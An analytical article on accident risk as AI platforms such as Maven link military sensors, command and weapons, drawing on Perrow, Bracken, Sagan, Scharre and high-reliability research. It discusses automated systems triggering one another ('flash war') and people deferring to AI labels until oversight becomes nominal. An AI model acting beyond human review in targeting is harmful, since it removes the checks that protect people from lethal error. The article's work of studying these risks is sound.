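# Tight coupling risks when AI links military command systems

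## What is being linked, and what tight coupling means

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. It includes radars and the crews who watch them, the radio networks that pass reports and orders, the staffs who choose targets, and the rules on who may order a weapon fired. For most of the past century, armed forces built these pieces separately, each for one service or task. They are now linking the pieces, increasingly with artificial intelligence (AI) software that combines reports from many sensors, finds objects in imagery and proposes targets.

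Commanders want these connections because they save time. The main worry about them comes from research on industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technological systems will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them, because of how their parts connect. One of the two conditions he identified is tight coupling, where one event quickly forces the next and leaves little chance to notice and correct a mistake. Whether that describes a military network depends on what passes through its connections, and air defence is the clearest example.

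### From detection to engagement

Suppose an unknown aircraft flies towards an air base at 900 kilometres an hour, and a radar first detects it 300 kilometres away. The aircraft covers 15 kilometres a minute, so the defenders have 20 minutes before it arrives, and fewer if it can launch missiles from a distance. Every step after detection uses some of that time.

The radar sends out radio pulses and receives echoes. A single echo could come from a bird, weather or a hill. When successive echoes fit the path of a moving object, the system opens a track, a record of that object's position, course and identity. The identity is "unknown" at first. Most people further along the chain work from the track and never look at the radar returns, so any mistake in the track passes to them.

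A data link is a radio network, such as Link 16, that passes tracks and orders between ships, aircraft and ground units. When two radars each report a track, an operator or a computer must judge whether the tracks describe one object or two. Combining reports from several sensors into one picture is called sensor fusion. It can give a steadier and more accurate track than either radar could alone, but errors in fusion can show one aircraft as two or attach one aircraft's identity to another's track.

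Identification often begins with IFF (identification friend or foe), an electronic challenge and reply that marks an aircraft as friendly. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly crew may have a faulty transponder or the wrong code, and an airliner cannot answer a coded military challenge. Operators therefore also compare the track with flight plans and air corridors, and consider how the aircraft is behaving.

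U.S. Air Force doctrine distinguishes the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit forces against it (for example, by sending fighters towards it) and the authority to engage, or attack, it. The area air defence commander can delegate these authorities to regional or sector commanders, and the doctrine favours delegating them to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement allow. Because the authorities are separate, a wrong identification does not by itself release a weapon.

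The last step links a weapon to the target. Under *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine for countering air and missile threats, controllers point out targets to fighter crews, supply an identification when they have one, and may steer the crews towards the target. Planners have to work out beforehand which weapons can destroy which threats. Against ballistic missiles, they try to place batteries so that crews can fire, check the result, and fire again only if necessary ("shoot-look-shoot"). The doctrine recommends this mainly to save interceptors, but checking the result also adds a pause to the fastest part of the chain.

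A warning process runs alongside all this. Satellites detect a missile launch, computers predict where the missile will land, and the commander's staff alert the forces in danger. *JP 3-01* also calls for an "all clear" procedure when a warning turns out to be false.

### What separation provided

Much of the separation between military systems came from the way governments bought them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that the Department of Defense largely put the performance of each new weapon system ahead of its ability to connect with others. The services also developed capabilities for their own needs, with incompatible data formats and different levels of classification. But the separation was never complete. By the early 1960s the US Navy was using a computer system and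 a data link, Link 11, to coordinate ships whose missile ranges overlapped, although crews still did much of the work by hand.

Gaps between systems in today's operations centres lead to what officials call "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst sits among several displays, reads data from each, and types the results into another system. GAO describes this as inefficient and too slow for the number of targets commanders now expect to handle.

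Retyping data from one system into another is inefficient, but it has side effects that matter for safety, even though nobody designed it as a safeguard. It imposes a delay, so an error in one system does not reach the next at once. It gives a second person the chance to notice that a report makes no sense or conflicts with the neighbouring screen. It also keeps faults from spreading, because software that corrupts one database cannot corrupt another when the only connection between them is a person retyping the data.

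These benefits have limits. A tired analyst will copy a wrong coordinate as given and may mistype a correct one. Delay slows corrections as well as errors. Separate systems can also create a hazard by leaving a missile crew without another service's tracks of friendly aircraft. A second opinion is useful only if it rests on different evidence. *JP 3-01* deliberately provides for this in missile defence. Radars rely on satellite data for where to look, but planners must also assign radars to watch likely launch areas and detect missiles independently. Linked systems can therefore keep independent checks if someone plans for both.

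### Three kinds of link

The simplest link carries data, such as a track or an order, from one place to another without changing it, as Link 11 did and Link 16 does. If the track is wrong, the link passes on the error, but the recipient can in principle ask the sender what the radar detected.

Other links merge data from separate reports into a new record. The commander sees one symbol on the map and may not see that two sensors disagreed. The resulting error may not exist in any of the original reports, which makes it hard to trace.

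A third kind recommends or triggers action. Its output is a ranked list of targets, a proposed match between weapon and target, or an order. The difference between recommending and triggering is whether a person must approve the step before it happens.

An AI link is a connection between command systems in which AI software interprets, merges, ranks or forwards what passes through it. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled platform built by Palantir, whose core function is merging data and which also supports targeting and planning. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, describes it combining objects that computer vision has detected in drone video and satellite images with troop records, logistics and supply data. Maven also makes recommendations and, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as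 core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, "analyses battlefield data and identifies targets".

Public accounts of Maven do not describe automatic triggering. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official described a process in which the platform produces targets and people then review them. Automatic firing long predates modern AI. Air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes for decades, using rules that engineers wrote in advance.

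### CJADC2 and the Maven Smart System

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies. The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019 and added "Combined" in 2023 to include foreign partners. CJADC2 is a concept for guiding many purchases and is not a single machine or contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) gave an early description of it as a concept to connect sensors from all the services.

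The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act". In the "make sense" stage, machines are to extract and consolidate data directly from the sensors, and AI is to help speed up the commander's decisions. The strategy also includes integration with nuclear command and communications "where appropriate", but does not list the cases.

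Progress has been uneven. Officials first promoted the idea as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that aim as unrealistic and unhelpful. In February 2024 the Pentagon announced a first basic version, which linked some existing software and data feeds. An October 2024 document listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, including tracking targets continuously, generating courses of action and selecting the best, managing authorities such as rules of engagement, and sharing data with allies. But GAO reported in April 2025 that several combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or of a particular type, could not explain how their projects fitted the plan.

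Maven has spread faster than the broader concept it belongs to. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to detect and track objects in drone and satellite images and video. The platform that grew out of it won a five-year, $480 million contract in May 2024. In *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, Albon (2024) expected the platform to have thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

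On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a dedicated line in the defence budget. In his memo, he called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. From 1 October the Marine Corps made Maven accounts available to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its instruction covers.

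These user counts measure reach, not tight coupling. Someone who opens Maven to check on a fuel delivery adds to the total without linking any sensor more closely to a weapon. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports a more relevant remark by the Pentagon's AI chief, that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, so analysts now have fewer tools that might disagree with one another.

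The same official, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about 340 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes. The figure doesn't show how many of the targets the software proposed, how long people spent reviewing each one, or how many were mistakes.

Another such project in the United States, besides Maven, is the next-generation command system that the Army is building with the company Anduril in the lead. According to Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*, the Army planned to have two divisions working together on it by the end of 2026.

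Much less is public about other countries. China is pursuing Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, a concept that Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, describes as either a counterpart to CJADC2 or a countermeasure. It relies on linked command, communications, intelligence and surveillance networks to coordinate firepower quickly and expose an opponent's weaknesses. That description comes from the Pentagon's report on Chinese military power, so it reflects a rival's view, and it gives little idea of how much of the work AI does. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Ukraine's Delta system gives its units a shared digital map of the battlefield.

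### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's theory sorts systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. In a linear system, parts affect one another in an expected order, subsystems are separate, and operators can observe directly what is happening. In a complex system, parts share components and feed back on one another, and operators depend on indirect readings. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed sequence, delay is not possible, and there is only one way to reach the goal. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or use a substitute.

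The two properties vary independently, and Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* has a civilian example for each combination.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can easily understand what happened, but they cannot stop the failure from spreading to other parts. In a nuclear plant, small failures can combine in ways nobody expected, while the process continues and leaves operators little time to find the cause. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and a supervisor can stop the line. A university has many unexpected interactions, some of them welcome, but a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or withdraw a bad decision.

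Perrow counts weapon systems among those that are both complex and tightly coupled. Weapon systems are a broad category, and he lists characteristics without a unit of measurement, so where a particular network belongs is a matter of judgement. A system's coupling can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when technology made separation rules and narrow routes feasible, which gave controllers more slack.

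Military links affect both complexity and coupling. Merging mostly adds complexity. If five displays draw on one fused feed, their agreement doesn't confirm that the feed is right, and a fault in it will make all five wrong. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Triggering mostly tightens coupling, because it removes the wait between a report and a response.

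Perrow also writes that in loosely coupled systems, buffers and redundancies are "fortuitously available", meaning that people find slack nobody planned. In tightly coupled systems, designers have to build it in. The analyst's swivel-chair retyping was unplanned slack. Once software does that job, the only slack left is what someone has deliberately provided, such as separate authorities to identify and engage, an independently assigned radar, or a pause between shots.

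### Coupling of information and coupling of action

Military systems can be coupled in two ways. Informational coupling means that a change in what one system records quickly changes what another displays. Action coupling means that an event in one system quickly starts or forces an act in another, such as launching fighters, raising an alert or firing a weapon.

Systems can be closely coupled in the information they share without being coupled in action, and the reverse is also possible. GAO describes a change at US Central Command, where planners used to collect operational and logistics information separately and combine it in documents and slides. After the Pentagon joined the two data systems, users could immediately see the supply problems that a proposed plan might cause. The information is closely coupled, but nothing moves until a commander gives an order. In contrast, a standing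 instruction to launch fighters whenever a siren sounds couples action while passing almost no information.

With informational coupling alone, a false track may appear on hundreds of screens within seconds, but it causes harm only if someone acts on it, and any of those viewers might object. With action coupling, the error can cause harm before anyone has examined it. The separate authorities in Air Force doctrine loosen action coupling, even where informational coupling is very tight.

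In practice, a system that only recommends can behave much like one that triggers when time is short. In the example of the unknown aircraft, an officer with 20 minutes can telephone a civilian controller or send a fighter to look. *JP 3-01* stresses the short flight times of ballistic missiles. An officer with two minutes, and no source except the fused picture, still has the formal power to refuse but little basis for using it.

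Firm evidence shows that the United States is tightening the coupling of information. The evidence that it is doing the same for action is thinner and mostly concerns plans. According to the 2022 strategy, AI tools will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", under which a defined event would trigger permission to act without a new request up the chain of command. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop regarded information-sharing platforms as fundamentally different from command-and-control platforms, and wanted to see how far the Pentagon would turn Maven into a platform for command and control. The Pentagon declined to comment on whether Maven would become the centrepiece of its CJADC2 work.

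## The case that accidents in linked systems are unavoidable

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He used the term "normal accident" for an accident that arises from complexity and tight coupling themselves. "Normal" here means inherent in the system, not frequent.

The Three Mile Island accident began with a leaking seal. Moisture from the leak got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator failed as well. All this happened in 13 seconds. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the operators took eight minutes to discover the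 closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open relief valve.

### Perrow's argument

The reasoning in Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999), the updated edition of the book that made the theory known, can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings. Designers can prepare for the failures they foresee.
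2. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and for a critical period the operators cannot understand what is happening.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before anyone can isolate it. Recovery depends mostly on safeguards that designers built in beforehand, and they built those for the failures they had foreseen.
4. Training, quality control and better design make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out, partly because each added safeguard creates new interactions.
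5. Some systems are both complex and tightly coupled.
6. Therefore, those systems will sooner or later have serious accidents, however well people run them.

The argument depends on both the second and third premises, because people could still contain the failure if a system had only one of the two properties. Critics mostly attack the fourth premise.

Perrow still thought that trying harder to prevent accidents would help a great deal. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, though, he saw only three choices: accept the risk, shut the system down or radically redesign it.

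Perrow's chart of systems places military early warning beside nuclear plants, but "military adventures" beside universities, which are loosely coupled. That fits how campaigns usually work, since a commander can often postpone an attack or send a different unit. In his terms, linking command systems risks making ordinary operations more like early warning.

### The centralisation dilemma

Perrow also argued that no organisation can be fully suited to running such a system. Complexity requires local discretion, because when failures combine in a way no procedure covers, the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling requires central control, because an improvised step in one place immediately affects all the others, so everyone has to respond quickly and together. A system with both properties needs both kinds of authority at the same time. Perrow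 describes going over this problem endlessly and concludes that "we could not find a way to have both".

Suppose the crew of an air-defence battery sees a track behaving oddly and suspects a software fault. If the crew may hold fire on its own judgement, it might spare a friendly aircraft, but it might also leave a gap in the coverage that neighbouring batteries were relying on. If the crew must obey the network, no such gap opens, but the people best placed to notice the fault cannot act on their suspicion.

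Under the "pre-approved, event-driven" authorities in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy, commanders would decide centrally in advance and units would then act at once. But commanders can approve responses in advance only to events that somebody has imagined, so these authorities don't resolve the dilemma where it is sharpest, in events that nobody foresaw.

Perrow's evidence suggests that the conflict between central and local control is a matter of degree. He found that operators in some chemical plants overrode the central automatic system, separated parts of the plant and shut down the affected ones by hand. He considered these plants less complex and less tightly coupled than the extreme cases, admitted that he did not know the industry well, and expected that combining the two kinds of control would be a continuous and expensive problem. So an organisation can have some of both, but combining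 them gets harder as the system becomes more complex and more tightly coupled.

### Alerts and compound events

Nuclear forces are the clearest military case. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay from the late 1980s, the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken argued that the greatest change in those forces over the previous 25 years was a shift from loose to tight coupling. The United States and the Soviet Union had linked their warning systems to the command of their weapons, so a disturbance in one part could quickly grow and spread through the whole system.

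Bracken explained why nuclear forces became tightly coupled. A conventional army can lose one part and save the rest because its parts are loosely coupled. But a single enemy submarine near the coast might destroy much of a nuclear force's bomber fleet or kill the national leadership. Commanders therefore try to manage every small threat from the centre, relying on immediate warning and responses arranged in advance. The tight coupling was deliberate and intended as protection.

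He conceded that the system's many checks worked well against a single fault in peacetime, and that accidental war from one failure had become much less likely than it had been 25 years earlier. American commands dealt safely with about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982, including the best-known ones of 1979 and 1980.

Bracken worried that going on alert removes some of the checks that slow a force down in peacetime, so coupling tightens just as more reports reach headquarters. Each side's sensors may also pick up the other side's precautions. He compared this with the summer of 1914, when mobilisation orders in one country prompted orders in the next. Nothing malfunctioned, but each alert moved Europe closer to war, and there was no mechanism for moving back.

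Compound events, in which several incidents happen close together in time, are harder to guard against than single faults. Designers can prepare for a broken chip or a flock of birds, but not for every combination of these incidents and every way people might react.

Bracken's main example comes from the night of 5 November 1956. Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, and an uprising was under way in Hungary. Moscow had sent London and Paris a strong warning, and that afternoon the White House received a Soviet proposal for joint military action at Suez. Four reports then arrived:

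- Unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, and the Turkish air force had gone on alert.
- A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters were over Syria.
- A British Canberra bomber had been shot down over Syria. Only Soviet MiGs could reach a Canberra at its usual height.
- A Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles, the strait between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. Analysts had long treated this as a sign of coming war.

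General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that the events "might trigger off all the NATO operations plan", which then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Every report had a harmless explanation. The reported jets were swans picked up on radar. The reported hundred fighters were a much smaller escort bringing Syria's president home from Moscow. The Canberra had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise.

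The reports were alarming because they came together and seemed to confirm one another, though they were unrelated. Bracken expected this to happen more often as warning systems monitored more things over a wider area, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that each of 20 independent sensors gives a false report on one night in 20. At least four will give false reports on the same night fewer than two nights in 100. With 80 such sensors, this will happen on 57 nights in 100.

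The Suez case is better evidence about compound events than about tight coupling. It involved no AI, and Bracken calls the warning systems of 1956 primitive. People assembled the false picture from separate reports, and no attack followed. Bracken plausibly argues that the same coincidence would be more dangerous in a tightly coupled force on alert, but the Suez case does not test that claim.

### When safeguards cause accidents

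The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the argument more systematically in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared how well normal accident theory and research on high-reliability organisations explained the safety record of US nuclear weapons. High-reliability organisations run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. No accidental nuclear war had happened, so the record at first seemed to favour the more optimistic high-reliability research.

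UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reproduces Sagan's comparison. These are its main points:

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | Good organisation and management can prevent them | They are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
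| Safety | It is the organisation's first goal | It competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | It makes a reliable system out of unreliable parts | It adds complexity, hides faults and encourages risk-taking |
| Training | Constant practice and simulation maintain reliability | Nobody can train for events they have not imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn by trial and error | Denial, poor reporting and rewritten history get in the way |

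The two sides disagree most directly about redundancy, the practice of adding spare parts or duplicate checks. The case for it rests on multiplying the odds of failure. If two radars are each out of action on one day in 1,000, and their failures are fully independent, both will be out together on one day in a million. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both, they will be out together on roughly one day in 90,000, about 11 times as often. A third radar with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

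Common-cause failures like this have overcome much larger safety margins. Scharre recounts that at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

A safeguard can also cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the case. The paper criticises both schools of thought named in its title but accepts Perrow's point about redundancy. Perrow also notes that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

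Adding sensors to a warning network can increase false alarms. If either of two sensors can raise the alarm alone, the second makes the network less likely to miss an attack but adds its own false alarms. People may also take greater risks because they believe a backup will catch any mistake.

Sagan's best-known test case for redundancy is the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule Air Base in Greenland on 21 January 1968. Thule had one of the large radars that would give the United States its first warning of a missile attack. If the radar's signals stopped, commanders needed to know whether Soviet weapons had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. The Air Force therefore kept a bomber circling nearby to watch the base, as a backup for the warning system. The bomber that crashed was carrying four thermonuclear bombs.

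That day a fire broke out in the cabin and the crew had to bail out. One of the seven men died. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan asked what would have happened if the bomber had struck the radar station. Commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft sent to check on it at the same moment, as they expected to in a real attack. An accidental nuclear explosion at the base would have made an attack seem even more likely. The bomber, a backup meant to check such warnings, could therefore have caused a false one.

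This argument concerns what could have happened, since the aircraft missed the radar and the bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion. Even so, Thule shows that planners had overlooked a dangerous interaction between two safety measures, the kind of oversight Perrow's second premise describes. It does not show that redundancy is harmful overall. In 1980, independent checks helped officers recognize a false missile warning, because other satellites and radars showed nothing. The Thule bomber was a less independent check because it was in the same place as the radar it was meant to check.

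### Learning from near misses

Sagan's account of normal accident theory gives reasons to doubt that organisations learn reliably from their narrow escapes. People avoid blame, leave things out of reports and later retell events in a way that makes the organisation look competent. More reliable learning might make accidents steadily rarer, even in a complex system.

Perrow gives the civilian example of a TWA airliner that crashed into a mountain in Virginia in 1974, after a confusing map and air traffic control messages led its crew to misread the situation. United Airlines had already warned its pilots of that hazard through an internal reporting scheme, but TWA had no such scheme. The following year the US government set up a national one, run by NASA instead of the aviation regulator, which promised immunity except in extreme cases. It went on to receive more than 4,000 reports a year.

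Organisations can learn from near misses, but people reported them only after they were given immunity and an independent body collected the reports. Military units may find both harder to arrange, because secrecy limits who can read a report and people who admit mistakes can be disciplined.

A near miss can also support opposite conclusions. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, some people concluded that the warning system had worked, because nobody launched anything. Bracken thought the point was how far a small fault had travelled. Both readings fit the facts, so an organisation can easily choose the one it prefers.

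### Autonomous weapons and AI

In 2016 Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. He argued that the damage a failing weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. A person who must approve every shot can halt the weapon after the first mistake, but a weapon acting alone could continue until it ran out of ammunition. If many weapons of the same type shared the fault, they could all fail at once.

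Scharre also pointed out that military systems face enemies who look for ways to make them fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. A fault that testers consider extremely rare may become common once an enemy learns how to cause it. Scharre warned, too, of a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems trigger each other.

The UNIDIR paper, published the same year, located the problem of complexity within the software itself. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on a large number of internal values that even its operators cannot fully interpret. Engineers at the time could test such a system but could not formally prove how it would behave. The paper also questioned whether a person and a machine can back each other up, since someone who cannot see what the software is doing has no independent basis for correcting it.

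The UNIDIR paper's remarks on planning software are the most relevant to linked command systems. Common definitions of an autonomous weapon cover what the weapon does after launch. The paper warned that these definitions could miss failures in software that helps people choose targets and plan strikes before launch. Such software would include platforms like Maven.

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) credited the UNIDIR paper to the researcher John Borrie and extended the argument to AI in general. He thought many AI applications might be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. One of his reasons was that, with some AI systems, nobody knows what a near miss would look like, so a run of good results may give little warning of a serious failure.

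Maas accepted that the risk is lower where human organisations act slowly on the software's output, and where everyone involved wants the system to be safe, but he argued that neither exception applies on a battlefield. That seems right for missile defence, but it is too sweeping for military planning, where staffs may spend hours on a proposal before anyone acts on it. By Maas's own reasoning, such a planning tool is less exposed to normal accidents as long as the staff keep taking that time.

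In *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (2026), Dejan Vuletić, a researcher at the University of Defence in Belgrade, addresses the slower work of military decision-making. The paper gives the example of a fusion system that classifies ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement. Once the label appears on shared displays, people at several levels of command treat it as their starting point, even though the original signal was uncertain. Commanders who are short of time then check that the procedure is correct and stop asking whether the label is correct. It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible, because many people have approved a decision that none of them fully examined.

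A system that only recommends action can have the same effect as one that triggers it, because officers may treat its output as settled even when they are free to wait.

None of these four works measures how often AI-linked systems fail. They argue from theory and accidents in other fields. Vuletić describes his findings as conceptual propositions rather than tested results. Scharre's main military cases, in which US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, involved older automation rather than modern AI.

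### Can the theory be tested?

A theory that predicts an accident sooner or later is hard to refute. If a system runs for 40 years without one, the theory's defenders can answer that 40 years was not long enough. An accident may not support the theory either, because complex systems also have ordinary accidents in which one known part fails in a known way.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a Patriot battery that lost precision in tracking incoming missiles during the 1991 Gulf War after running for a long time without a restart. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but specialists already understood the fault and had written a software patch. They gave the patch low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. The study attributes the accident to a lack of contact between the soldiers who used the system and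 the contractors who wrote its software, and does not consider it a normal accident.

Perrow could accept that verdict, since he never said that every accident in such a system is a normal accident. But then an investigator has to decide in each case whether anyone could have foreseen what happened, and nearly any failure looks foreseeable in hindsight.

The theory also needs a way to measure complexity and coupling that does not depend on a system's accident record. If analysts classify a system as loosely coupled because it has proved safe, the theory becomes circular. Researchers disagree even about familiar cases such as air traffic control. Perrow's chart lists airways as tightly coupled but linear rather than complex. Researchers on high-reliability organisations have used US air traffic control as evidence that complex, tightly coupled systems can be run safely. Dulac and colleagues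 reply that US air traffic control is neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart.

Coupling is much easier to measure than complexity, because nobody can count unforeseen interactions in advance. For a military network, one could record how long an event in one system takes to force an action in another, and compare that with how long operators need to recognise an error. At Three Mile Island, the faults combined within 13 seconds, but the operators needed more than two hours to find one of them. The measurements would have to cover alerts and combat as well as peacetime, because coupling tightens when forces go on alert.

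A more modest, testable version of the theory holds that, for the same amount of use, more complex and more tightly coupled systems have more accidents of the kind Perrow described. Researchers could rate the complexity and coupling of a set of systems without knowing their accident records, then compare the ratings with the records. For AI-linked command systems, armed forces would also have to release data on how much the systems are used and how often they fail.

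### What "inevitable" leaves open

Perrow wrote that the word "normal" was "not a statement of frequency", adding: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Readers have often taken him to mean more than this. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by the US government's health-care research agency, describes settings where a major accident becomes more likely over time, whatever steps people take. That could mean either that the chance of having had at least one accident grows as the years pass, or that each year is more dangerous than the last. Perrow's argument supports only the first reading.

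If the chance of an accident in any year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a yearly chance of 1 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of an accident over 50 years. A system with a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent has about half of 1 per cent. A government would be right to treat the two systems very differently, even though an accident is certain in both given unlimited time.

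An eventual accident is certain only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year as engineers find and remove faults. The chance of ever having an accident then stays below 2 per cent, however long the system runs. Real organisations may never improve so steadily, and new software can bring new faults. But judging whether the risk falls fast enough requires evidence beyond the structure of the system.

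Heavy use makes accidents more likely. A Pentagon advisory panel that Scharre quotes estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 Iraq war. With that many encounters, even a tiny chance of error in each one can lead to deaths. The same applies to a platform that processes hundreds of targets a day.

The best reply to Perrow concerns his fourth premise. Dulac and colleagues argue that he treats redundancy as the only engineering route to safety. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts, and several of these measures reduce complexity. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

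The theory survives this reply as a conditional claim that accidents will happen as long as a system stays both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow himself listed radical redesign as an option. The remaining disagreement is over how much safety a redesign can add, and how much speed or capability commanders would give up for it. Dulac and colleagues accept that designers often choose complex, tightly coupled systems because such systems do more and work more efficiently. Armed forces give the same reasons for linking their command systems.

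## The case that organisation and design can prevent them

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that should have failed if Perrow was right. They chose US air traffic control, the Pacific Gas & Electric power grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. All three did hazardous work under severe time pressure and had very few serious accidents. The researchers accepted that Perrow's idea fitted much of the evidence and asked why these organisations seemed to be exceptions. Their work founded the study of high-reliability organisations. Safety engineers have since been optimistic for a different reason, because designers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled a system will be.

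### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard the carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise, following them through training and across the Pacific. A carrier launches and lands jets on one short, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost all leave within 40 months. Nobody aboard knows every task needed to keep the aircraft flying.

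A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong. One senior officer described the ship's working arrangements, which changed with the task, as "overlays" on the formal ranks. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma about central and local control, because a crew can have both if everyone knows which applies at a given moment.

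The researchers also found overlapping checks. A landing jet catches a cable on the deck, and the crew must set the machinery behind the cable for that jet's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can tear off the jet's hook, and too light a setting can let the jet roll into the sea. Separate teams set the machinery's four engines by hand in different compartments, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listened to the settings. Experienced sailors listened mainly for anything that broke the usual pattern. There was no time to correct a mistake during the landing, but the checks gave several people a chance to catch it beforehand.

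By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on Enterprise, which required about a million individual settings, and there was no recorded case in which a wrong setting caused the loss of an aircraft. If the settings are independent, the true rate of such losses is unlikely to be above about three per million settings.

This depended on constant training. Sailors and officers rotated so often that nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers kept questioning old routines. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. Rochlin and colleagues judged the risks to people and equipment visibly higher. This is the closest their study comes to an experiment, though it rests on their observations rather than a count of accidents.

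Another habit is paying attention to small errors. In *Managing the Unexpected*, written with Kathleen Sutcliffe, the psychologist Karl Weick (2007) described troubled organisations in which people missed small failures, accepted simple diagnoses and took front-line work for granted. They also treated recovery as routine, and their experts deferred to those in authority. Reliable organisations do the reverse:

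- They are preoccupied with failure.
- They are reluctant to simplify.
- They stay sensitive to front-line operations.
- They are committed to resilience, the ability to recover from trouble.
- They defer to expertise.

In a tightly coupled system, a small error may be the only warning that comes early enough to use. But the aircraft carriers were worse at recording such errors than the theory suggests. Crews did not document wrong cable settings that were corrected in time, so nobody could count the near misses.

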